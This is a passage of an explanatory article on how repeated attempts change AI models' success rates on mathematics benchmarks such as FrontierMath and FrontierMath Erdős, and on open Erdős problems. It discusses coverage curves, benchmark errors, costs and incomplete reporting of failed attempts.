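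About 35 problems would remain unsolved after 32 attempts each, the number Suvarna and colleagues made at each of their terminal tasks. Only ten of these are impossible for the model. About 19 have a pass rate of 0.1 percent, and about six have a pass rate of 5 percent and would be unsolved through bad luck.

The curve can also mislead someone who tries to guess where it will end, because gains can shrink and then grow again. Going from 16 to 32 attempts adds 7.7 problems, the next doubling adds 5.3, and the one after that adds 2.2. An evaluator who stopped at 128 attempts, with coverage at 72, might reasonably conclude that the limit was about 75. With more attempts, however, problems in the third group start to add noticeably to coverage, which rises by 3.5 problems between 256 and 512 attempts and by 4.8 between 512 and 1,024. Shrinking gains show that a model is running out of problems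 it can solve in around the current number of attempts, but there may be another group that takes far more.

### Why a ceiling is so hard to confirm

Suppose instead that the last ten problems have a pass rate of one in a million rather than zero. There is no longer a ceiling, because the model would solve all 100 problems with unlimited attempts. But after 1,000 attempts at each problem, expected coverage is only 0.01 problems higher than before. Even after 10,000 attempts at each of the ten, the model has a 90 percent chance of having solved none of them. It would need about a million attempts at each to solve six of them on average.

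Schaeffer and colleagues ran into this limit when they fitted curves to the Pythia results. With n attempts per problem, they could not measure any pass rate between zero and 1/n. They knew how many problems had no successes, but not how the pass rates of those problems were distributed. So they chose a family of curves and picked the member that put the right share of problems into that lowest interval. The data contain no information about the curve's shape inside the interval, so the shape comes from the chosen family. This matters a great deal for large k, because the problems in that interval determine whether coverage keeps growing.

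### Predicting many attempts from few

Evaluators often want to know what a model would achieve in 1,000 attempts without running them all. They usually plot coverage for small numbers of attempts on logarithmic scales, draw a straight line through the points and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method worked badly on MATH and CodeContests, where the line sometimes rose above 100 percent coverage.

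The line can mislead partly because all its points come from the same attempts, so one lucky success raises many of them together, and some points are much less certain than others. Even perfect data could mislead, because a power law may appear only once the number of attempts is large. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1, it is 55 percent after one attempt and 9 percent after ten. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales gives 0.2 percent after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6 percent. The first term dominates early on and then becomes negligible, leaving a small group of hard problems that had little effect on the results of the first ten attempts.

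The beta-curve method of Kazdan and colleagues gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. If several problems tie, it picks the one with the fewest attempts. Under their formula for the ideal allocation, problems with a pass rate of about 1/(2k) should get the most attempts, where k is the number of attempts whose result is being predicted. For 1,000 attempts, that is a pass rate of about 1 in 2,000.

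Once the attempts are complete, the method finds the two parameters of the beta curve, α and β, that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The predicted share of unsolved problems after k attempts is then

U(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is a standard function called the beta function. In one comparison the method had 10,000 attempts to spend on a whole benchmark of between 100 and 200 problems, and its predictions came close to the results of 10,000 attempts at every problem. This is a large saving.

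However, the method can't predict a ceiling, because it assumes that every pass rate is above zero. In the 100-problem example, it would eventually be wrong by ten points, even if it fitted the first thousand attempts well. Kazdan and colleagues could not have detected such an error in their tests, because 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure pass rates below about 1 in 10,000. Their method is useful for planning a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, but much less useful for deciding whether the model can solve a problem at all.

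### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

By 2025, leading models solved most of the older mathematics sets on the first attempt. That October, Epoch AI tested repeated attempts on its own far harder benchmark, FrontierMath. The test used the 290 private problems in the lower three of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

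Earlier experiments had suggested that coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If this continued indefinitely, enough attempts would solve every problem in any benchmark. To test whether the pattern held for FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all the problems 32 times. Epoch AI raised the token limit for each attempt from 100,000 to 1 million so that it would not cause failures, and GPT-5 never reached the new limit. A software bug made the runs use the model's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one, but Epoch AI thinks this made little difference.

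OpenAI had also run ChatGPT Agent, a system that can search the web, 16 times on the same problems. The table shows both sets of results.

| Runs | GPT-5, problems solved | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, problems solved | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | | 80 (27%) | |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 5.4 points | 99 (34%) | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 4.5 points | 117 (40%) | 5.9 points |
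| 8 | 123 (43%) | 3.3 points | 130 (45%) | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 2.1 points | 142 (49%) | 4.0 points |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 1.5 points | | |

GPT-5 solved 49 more problems in 32 runs than in an average single run. But each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, doubling to 64 runs would add half a point, and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably never solve 50 percent of the problems, however many runs it had.

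The ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each provide a check on this conclusion. Epoch AI drew them at random from the problems that no model had solved in any run, and ran GPT-5 an extra 100 times on each. If GPT-5 had a pass rate of 1 percent on all ten, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in those 1,000 extra attempts. Its failure to do so is good evidence against the idea that most of the remaining problems needed only a modest number of further attempts.

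The 1,000 failed attempts are weaker evidence about rarer successes. If the pass rate on all ten problems were 0.1 percent, all 1,000 attempts would fail 37 percent of the time. Ten problems are also a small sample. Of the 290 problems, 125 had not been solved by any model. Even if 100 more attempts would have solved 31 of those 125, a random draw of ten would include none of the 31 about 5 percent of the time. Epoch AI says only that the check rules out a "gold mine" of problems that another 100 attempts could solve.

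### What other models added

Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its FrontierMath runs. Besides those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the pool included 52 runs of various models from Epoch AI's public leaderboard, 20 of o4-mini, one of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and six from other experiments. In total, 165 problems, or 57 percent of the benchmark, were solved at least once. The best score in any single run was 29 percent.

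The models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 problems, 140 were each solved by at least two of the six groups of runs. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14 such problems, far more than any other group.

The most likely reason is that ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the pool with web search. Epoch AI says that some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure published results, which a search could find. ChatGPT Agent differs from GPT-5 in other ways too, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is consistent with the point that a pass rate depends on the setup as well as the model. If a solution depends on a theorem that GPT-5 has never learned, another 32 runs without search will probably fail like the first 32. Letting the model look up the theorem could raise its pass rate from nearly zero to an ordinary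 level.

Epoch AI used the pooled results to estimate how many problems the models of October 2025 could ever solve. It began with the 57 percent they had already solved and added seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no good way to predict what the other models would add, so it assumed another six points, the same as for ChatGPT Agent, which brought the cap to 70 percent. The cap is generous in assuming that none of the new successes would overlap. Epoch AI also allowed for faulty questions or answers in 10 percent of the benchmark, so about 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond these models.

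### Slow growth or a real ceiling?

The estimate depends on the assumption that the gains will keep shrinking until they reach zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that coverage might instead be growing without limit but very slowly, for example as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of runs. Shrinking gains alone can't distinguish these two cases, because coverage can't exceed 100 percent, so its gains must eventually shrink in both.

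A better test is whether each doubling of the number of runs solves the same fraction of the remaining problems, as it should under a pure power law. GPT-5's second run solved about 8 percent of the problems left by the first, but going from 16 to 32 runs solved only 2.5 percent of those that remained. GPT-5's curve is therefore flattening faster than a power law would, as one would expect if a large group of problems were out of reach.

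ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, solved a nearly constant share of the remaining problems with each of four doublings in the number of runs (9.0, 9.4, 7.5 and 7.5 percent). If it kept solving 7.5 percent of the remainder with each doubling, its coverage would reach about 77 percent after 16,384 runs and continue to rise. Epoch AI's method, which assumes that each gain is about a percentage point smaller than the last, puts the limit at about 55 percent. Sixteen runs are too few to choose between these predictions.

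A ceiling has disappeared with more attempts before, although on much easier problems. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how the coverage of the Pythia models on GSM8K and MATH depends on the computation used to train them. With one attempt per GSM8K problem, their fitted curve levelled off, which suggested that no amount of training would get a model of this kind past a certain score. The limit weakened as they allowed more attempts and vanished by about 100, or by about 300 in a second fit that treated the model's size and the amount of training text separately. The single-attempt ceiling reflected how unreliable the models were on problems they could sometimes solve.

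GPT-5's plateau is harder to explain in this way, because it appeared after the model had already had 32 attempts at every problem. The remaining problems may still include a group like the 20 in the worked example, with pass rates of 0.1 percent or less. Neither the 32 runs nor the extra 1,000 attempts could rule that out. The difference between rarely solved and unsolvable hardly matters to someone who can afford only 100 attempts, because most of the remaining problems were out of reach with that many, but it would matter to someone who could afford 10,000.

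### Faulty problems in the 2025 test

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the ceiling. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems, but allowed for 10 percent to be cautious.

It turned out to be much too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June and reports that it fixed 123 problems in the lower three tiers and removed another five. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and says that scores rose across the board.

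There were enough faults to account for a good part of the 125 problems that no model had solved in 2025. The faults also weaken the check in which GPT-5 failed 1,000 further attempts. The ten problems in that check came from those that every model had failed, where faulty problems are most likely to be. If the answer key was wrong for several of the ten, the check tested fewer valid problems than it seemed to.

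The estimated cap of 70 percent therefore came partly from the benchmark. It also applied only to the models of the time. A later model, Claude Fable 5, scored 87 percent on the corrected problems.

### Repeated runs with newer models

Epoch AI has run smaller tests of the same kind on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Tier 4 originally had 50 research-level problems, two of them public. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs. Only four were the same, so the two runs together solved eight. The scores alone, 13 percent both times, don't show that a third of the solved problems had changed. At that point, models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once.

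Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* repeats the exercise with a 2026 model. GPT-5.4 solved 38 percent of the Tier 4 problems in at least one of ten additional runs, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version, also reached 38 percent, but in a single run. It too solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The number of problems solved at least once by any model rose to 20 of 48, or 42 percent.

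In September 2026 that share reached 100 percent, after Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98 percent, so Astra did not solve every problem in the run behind that score.

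Most of the growth in Tier 4 coverage came from new models, with a few problems added by repeated runs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have solved the rest with enough attempts. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-5 thousands of times on the corrected problems, and there is little practical reason to do that when a newer model solves nearly all of them in a single run.

More computation can still help a strong model. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose solutions its organisers already knew. A single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Together, the five systems solved all ten. These results don't give a pass@k, because they don't come from repeated runs of one setup, but they show that Astra could do more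 than it did in one query. A system built on the weaker model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none.

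## What have repeated attempts achieved on open problems in mathematics?

FrontierMath and First Proof use problems that somebody has already solved. Failed attempts are even harder to interpret on open problems, where success may be impossible. AI models solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, but companies often published the most impressive results without saying how many attempts had failed.

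### The unit distance conjecture

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. On a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

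OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say how many it contained, so nobody outside the company can work out what share the model solved. After checking the proof, OpenAI also measured how often its models solved this one problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. It published the rates as a chart, with no figures in the text. The rates cover only this problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it, so they don't show how the model did on the rest of the collection.

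In No Priors' podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the budget for the successful attempt "dirt cheap" and said that the company had simply been curious about what a new model could do.

An older model may have been able to find the disproof too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* describes how Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. According to Noam Brown, one way to get the disproof from GPT-5.5 is to ask it for a list of possible strategies, pick a promising one and tell the model to explore it, repeating this several times. An automated system could explore every strategy on the list and would need no hint. Brown guessed that it would probably find the disproof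 for between $1,000 and $100,000.

If that guess is right, GPT-5.5 could have solved the problem before OpenAI's internal model did, although a few ordinary attempts would probably all have failed. But the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that the conjecture was false, which helps a lot when choosing a strategy.

### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten more long-standing problems, all from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. One result gives a limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and two others settle questions that Erdős asked about graphs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per result. Willison (2026), in a blog post that day, gave the cost as just under $2,000 per result, which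 is ten times too high.

OpenAI calculated the cost using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so a customer would have paid closer to $4,000 for the same tokens. The figure covers finding the arguments, but not writing them up or formalising them in Lean afterwards.

The $2,000 figure also leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI calls the ten "a selection" and doesn't say how many problems it tried, as Willison also noticed. The figure is therefore a good guide to how much computation a successful search used, but a poor estimate of what it would cost to look for ten more results like these.

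### Tao's criticism of the evidence

The mathematician Terence Tao criticises this way of reporting results in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

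A list of successes doesn't show how often a model succeeds unless the failures are reported too. Ten solutions might come from 12 problems, which would mean the model solves most of what it tries, or from 2,000, which would mean it solves one in 200. The number of attempts at each problem also matters, because if a model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries the same problem ten times will usually fail.

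Some groups had already disclosed how many problems they tried. In May 2026 Google reported that an agent it ran on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems had resolved nine of them, or 2.5 percent. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, because some are parts or variants of the same problem, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a problem as well as on how many the agent tried.

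Tao gives the second batch of First Proof problems as an example of better evidence. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. At least one solution passed for seven of the problems, and computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organisers reported the results for all ten, including the three that no system solved. But mathematicians had already solved every problem in the batch, so the results do not show how often a model succeeds on an open problem.

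### A fixed list of open problems

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, built FrontierMath Erdős to answer that question. Bloom runs an online catalogue of Erdős problems, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. From these he chose the 65 that seemed most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of these 65 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Two of the problems have several parts, so the set contains 68 separate conjectures.

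On FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so it can succeed on a false conjecture by disproving it. A conjecture would be impossible only if the axioms that Lean uses are too weak to prove or disprove it. On FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, a model must find objects such as graphs or polynomials that a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the benchmark's 50 problems have no solution of the required form, so a model would fail on those however many attempts it had.

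The two benchmarks also differ in the number of attempts they allow. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a limit of four attempts per problem for Open Problems, each with up to a million output tokens. FrontierMath Erdős allows one much longer attempt per conjecture, which ends when the model has a valid proof, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The model can run programs, search an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers and delegate parts of the work to other agents, but it has no internet access or human help.

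The Lean requirement makes false positives very unlikely, but a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. Some failures on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore be failures of formalisation, so the scores could understate how often the models found a solution.

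### One attempt at each conjecture

Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 percent. Two Claude models (Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

One of Astra's two results concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. Suppose that, after removing a few edges from any finite part of a graph, one can colour its points with two colours so that no remaining edge joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed edges grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. This disproved conjecture #74; the work cost $218 and took 15 hours.

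The other result, on conjecture #126, is about prime numbers. Take n different whole numbers, add every pair, and count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. In the 1930s Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this count is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than log n. Astra proved that it does, taking 16 hours and costing $247.

Epoch AI's software underestimated what Astra's attempts cost because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol instead. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually used between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices, which excluded one success, a $405 disproof of conjecture #1. They could not correct for how the error may have affected Astra's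 pacing, since Astra worked with a misleading figure for its remaining budget.

The scores are weak evidence about how the five models compare overall. A model that fails its only attempt at each of 68 conjectures could still have an average pass rate of up to 4.3 percent, by the same calculation as for 68 failures on one problem, and Astra's score is within that range. The two conjectures that Astra solved allow a better comparison, because Astra solved both in every later attempt. Another model as reliable on them would have solved both, but one with a 50 percent pass rate on each would have failed on both a quarter of the time.

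### Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times on the same conjectures. Epoch AI does not count these extra runs towards the benchmark score because they had larger budgets and various changes to the agent's setup, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Conjecture | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
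|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| #74 | Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| #126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| #548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

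Conjecture #1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open Erdős problem in the catalogue. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. If a set of n numbers starts at 1 and doubles each time, its largest member is 2^(n−1), or 50 percent of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that for all such sets, this percentage stays above some fixed positive level. Mathematicians had found sets that brought it down to about 22 percent, and Astra showed that it can be made as small as one likes.

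A solution that turns up in one attempt out of three need not be long or complicated. The conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962, #548, says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected graph without loops. Bloom and Adamczewski call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It considers every possible ordering of the n points and counts how often the point in first place has an edge to a point later in the ordering. Each edge can be used in two directions, and for each direction there are (n − 1)! orderings with the right point in first place. With m edges, the total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the graph does not contain a particular tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. So

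2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. Many mathematicians had proved special cases of the conjecture since 1962, and Astra failed in two of its three attempts.

Repeated attempts were also useful on #126, a conjecture that Astra always solved. Its four proofs include three different arguments, which show that the number of primes is at least a constant times n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), respectively. All three bounds grow faster than log n, so any of them answers Erdős's question, but the last is much stronger. Someone who stopped after one success might have found only the weakest. The six disproofs of #74 also use three different arguments, while the two disproofs of #1 seem to be essentially the same.

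### Retrying or spending more?

Astra's total rose from two conjectures to five, but the extra attempts differed from the benchmark run in budget and setup, so the increase can't be attributed to retrying alone. The cost of each success gives some idea of what mattered. The table shows how many of the same attempts would have succeeded under different spending limits, assuming a limit only cut attempts short and did not change how Astra worked.

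| Limit per attempt | #1 | #74 | #126 | #548 | #571 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $200 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $300 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $500 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $1,400 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With a $300 limit, all these attempts together would have solved the same two conjectures as the benchmark run. The budget mattered for #571, where the only success cost $617, more than the benchmark run allowed for any attempt. The more expensive disproof of #1 would also have exceeded the budget, and its 84 hours would have exceeded the time limit.

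On #548, by contrast, the pricing error led Astra to spend at least $545 in its failed benchmark attempt, and a later attempt proved the conjecture for $363. The later success therefore did not require the larger budget, and ordinary variation between runs is a plausible explanation. Astra had already disproved #1 during the benchmark run, although over budget, so that result was not a gain from retrying.

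The changes to the agent's setup might also have helped. Adamczewski had earlier tested two features of the agent, its software framework and the archive of papers, on conjectures about integer sequences. Neither made the models more accurate than a basic agent with few tools. So the changes may have had little effect on the Erdős problems too, but these are a different kind of problem, and Epoch AI has not tested each change separately on them.

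To separate the effects, someone would need to repeat the original setup several times on every conjecture and then do the same with a larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome such an experiment.

### What the extra attempts cost

Epoch AI says all its attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The $20,000 figure matches 68 attempts that each stop at $300. But most of them ran to about $550, so the benchmark run must have used around $37,000 of computation at Astra's real prices.

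The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566, about 2 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest went on attempts that found nothing, including some that infrastructure failures cut short. OpenAI's figure for its ten August results leaves out what it spent on problems it didn't solve. Astra's successful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős cost $326 on average, close to the roughly $400 per result that the August tokens would have cost at Astra's prices. If OpenAI had spent as much on failures as Epoch AI did, relative to its successes, the ten results would have cost it nearly $200,000 instead of $4,000. Its real spending could be much higher or lower than that. For example, it may have picked easier problems or used a better setup.

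Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 cost of an attempt by the 3 percent success rate to get an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. This estimate covers only the first attempt at each problem on the list. Across all attempts, Epoch AI paid about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The extra attempts produced fewer solutions per dollar, partly because most of them went to conjectures that Astra had already tried once and failed to resolve, and partly because they had larger budgets and cost about $1,400 each on average.

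### What 172 failures can rule out

Astra never resolved the other 63 conjectures. It completed between two and five attempts at 56 of them, or 172 attempts in total. This is very little evidence about any single conjecture. Two failures give a 95 percent upper bound of 78 percent on the pass rate, and five give a bound of 45 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent for one conjecture would take 299 failures, which would cost about $90,000 at $300 each.

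The 172 failures are stronger evidence when pooled. If Astra had a pass rate of 5 percent on every one of these conjectures, the chance of it failing every time would be about one in 7,000. The 95 percent upper bound on the average pass rate, weighted by the number of attempts on each conjecture, is 1.7 percent. This bound holds even if the pass rates differ, because for a given average, differences between the conjectures make an unbroken run of failures less likely.

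However, this group contains only conjectures that Astra never solved, so the bound of 1.7 percent is too low. A fairer method is to take every conjecture that Astra failed to solve in the benchmark run, including those it solved later, and count only the later attempts. Assuming that the 172 attempts include the benchmark run, as Epoch AI's wording suggests, there were 116 later attempts at the 56 conjectures and four at #548 and #571 combined. Two of those 120 attempts succeeded. That is also 1.7 percent, but this figure is an estimate rather than an upper bound, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 5.9 percent.

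Even with an average this low, there could be several conjectures that Astra would solve with a modest number of further attempts. If five of the 56 had a pass rate of 10 percent and the other 51 were out of reach, Astra would still fail on all five about 21 percent of the time with three attempts at each. The data are quite compatible with a few more cases like #548, but not with many. If 20 of the 56 had a pass rate of 10 percent, the chance of no success in three attempts at each would be 0.2 percent.

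The successes leave each conjecture's pass rate just as uncertain. One success in three attempts is consistent with a pass rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, so #548 and #571 may be rarely solved problems, or Astra may solve them about half the time with a large enough budget. #74 is the only one that Astra clearly solves more often than not, since six successes in six attempts would be unlikely with a pass rate below 61 percent.

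### Success per problem and success per attempt

In the FrontierMath Erdős results, Astra resolved five of 68 conjectures at least once, or 7.4 percent. For the 61 conjectures with results from more than one attempt, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3 percent. The two rates happen to be almost equal, but they measure different things, and more attempts would change them in different ways. More attempts can raise but not lower the share of conjectures solved at least once, while their effect on the share of successful attempts depends on which conjectures are attempted. Ten of the 14 successes came from #74 and #126, so another hundred attempts at those two would probably bring the success rate per attempt to about 40 percent without resolving any more conjectures.

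In its largest release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model on a wide range of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems and report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9.3 percent per problem. OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. If only full solutions count, the success rate falls to about 5.9 percent. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

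The table compares the results for which a success rate per problem is available with the August release, for which it is not.

| Results | Problems or statements tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | not disclosed | 10 | unknown |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
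| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9.3% |

The shares do not show which system is better, because the problems were selected differently. Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems, whereas Google's agent tried every problem that volunteers had already stated in Lean. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten.

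Knowing how many problems OpenAI tried partly answers Tao's criticism. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems and failed on roughly nine out of ten, whereas a reader who saw only the successes might think it could solve nearly any open problem. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it included statistics on the attempted problems, along with estimates of computation, to promote scientific transparency. But the announcement does not give the number of attempts per problem, so the success rate per attempt could be very different from the 9.3 percent success rate per problem.

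For simplicity, suppose all 4,000 problems had the same pass rate. The table shows what that rate would be for different numbers of attempts.

| Attempts at each problem | Pass rate that gives 9.3% of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% |
| 10 | about 1.0% |
| 100 | about 0.1% |

Real problems differ in difficulty, so the result of one attempt at each could also mean that the model reliably solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest. The number of attempts already made affects whether the roughly 3,600 failures are worth retrying. If each problem has had only one, a second attempt at all of them might well produce many new results, but after 100 attempts at each, another would probably add very little.

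OpenAI gives the average cost of a result as equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful publicly available service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000, a range that includes the average cost of Astra's successes on FrontierMath Erdős. As with the August release, this average excludes failures. The model failed on about ten problems for every one on which it succeeded, so if it used as much computation on each failure as on each success, the cost per result with failures included would be about 11 times as high.

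A success can also take far more computation than the average. The most striking result in the October release is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The model proved that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of this kind. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

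The October release also solved many of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including the five that Astra had resolved in Epoch AI's own attempts. At least 12 of the 63 conjectures on which Astra had always failed were therefore solvable. OpenAI's newer internal model produced many of these solutions, and it is unclear whether Astra could have found them with more attempts.

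## Why do researchers and evaluators stop after a few attempts?

Epoch AI completed only two to five attempts at most of the conjectures that Astra never resolved. Each attempt cost several hundred dollars, which is an obvious reason to stop. Psychologists and mathematicians have suggested other reasons, some supported by experiments and others by little more than anecdotes.

### Reading too much into a few failures

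People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971) by questioning research psychologists, who use statistics in their work. They asked how likely an experiment that had given a statistically significant result with 20 people was to give one again with a further group of ten. The median answer was 85 percent, but the correct figure is about 48 percent.

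Someone who makes the same mistake about a language model may see three failures and conclude that the model always fails on that problem. This is a plausible reason for stopping early, but the survey was about psychology experiments, so applying it to a model's failed attempts is an extrapolation.

In *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, Mitra (2026) describes failed attempts first-hand and gives little attention to chance. After OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Mitra gave GPT-5.5 two open problems from old papers on algorithms for wireless networks. The model used its extra-high reasoning setting, and Mitra had it rewrite the prompt in the style of OpenAI's, but it solved neither problem. Mitra thought both were much shallower than the unit distance problem and wondered why the model had failed. GPT-5.5 suggested that the famous problem was "culturally saturated". Mitra found it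 plausible that a well-known problem has many analogies and partial results for a model to use, unlike an obscure one.

That may be right, but the failures could also be bad luck. Mitra doesn't say how many attempts the model made. If it made two at each problem, and its pass rate on both problems was 10 percent, all four attempts would fail 66 percent of the time. OpenAI had also picked its success from a collection of Erdős problems, so two failures on Mitra's own problems aren't surprising.

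### Reputations for difficulty

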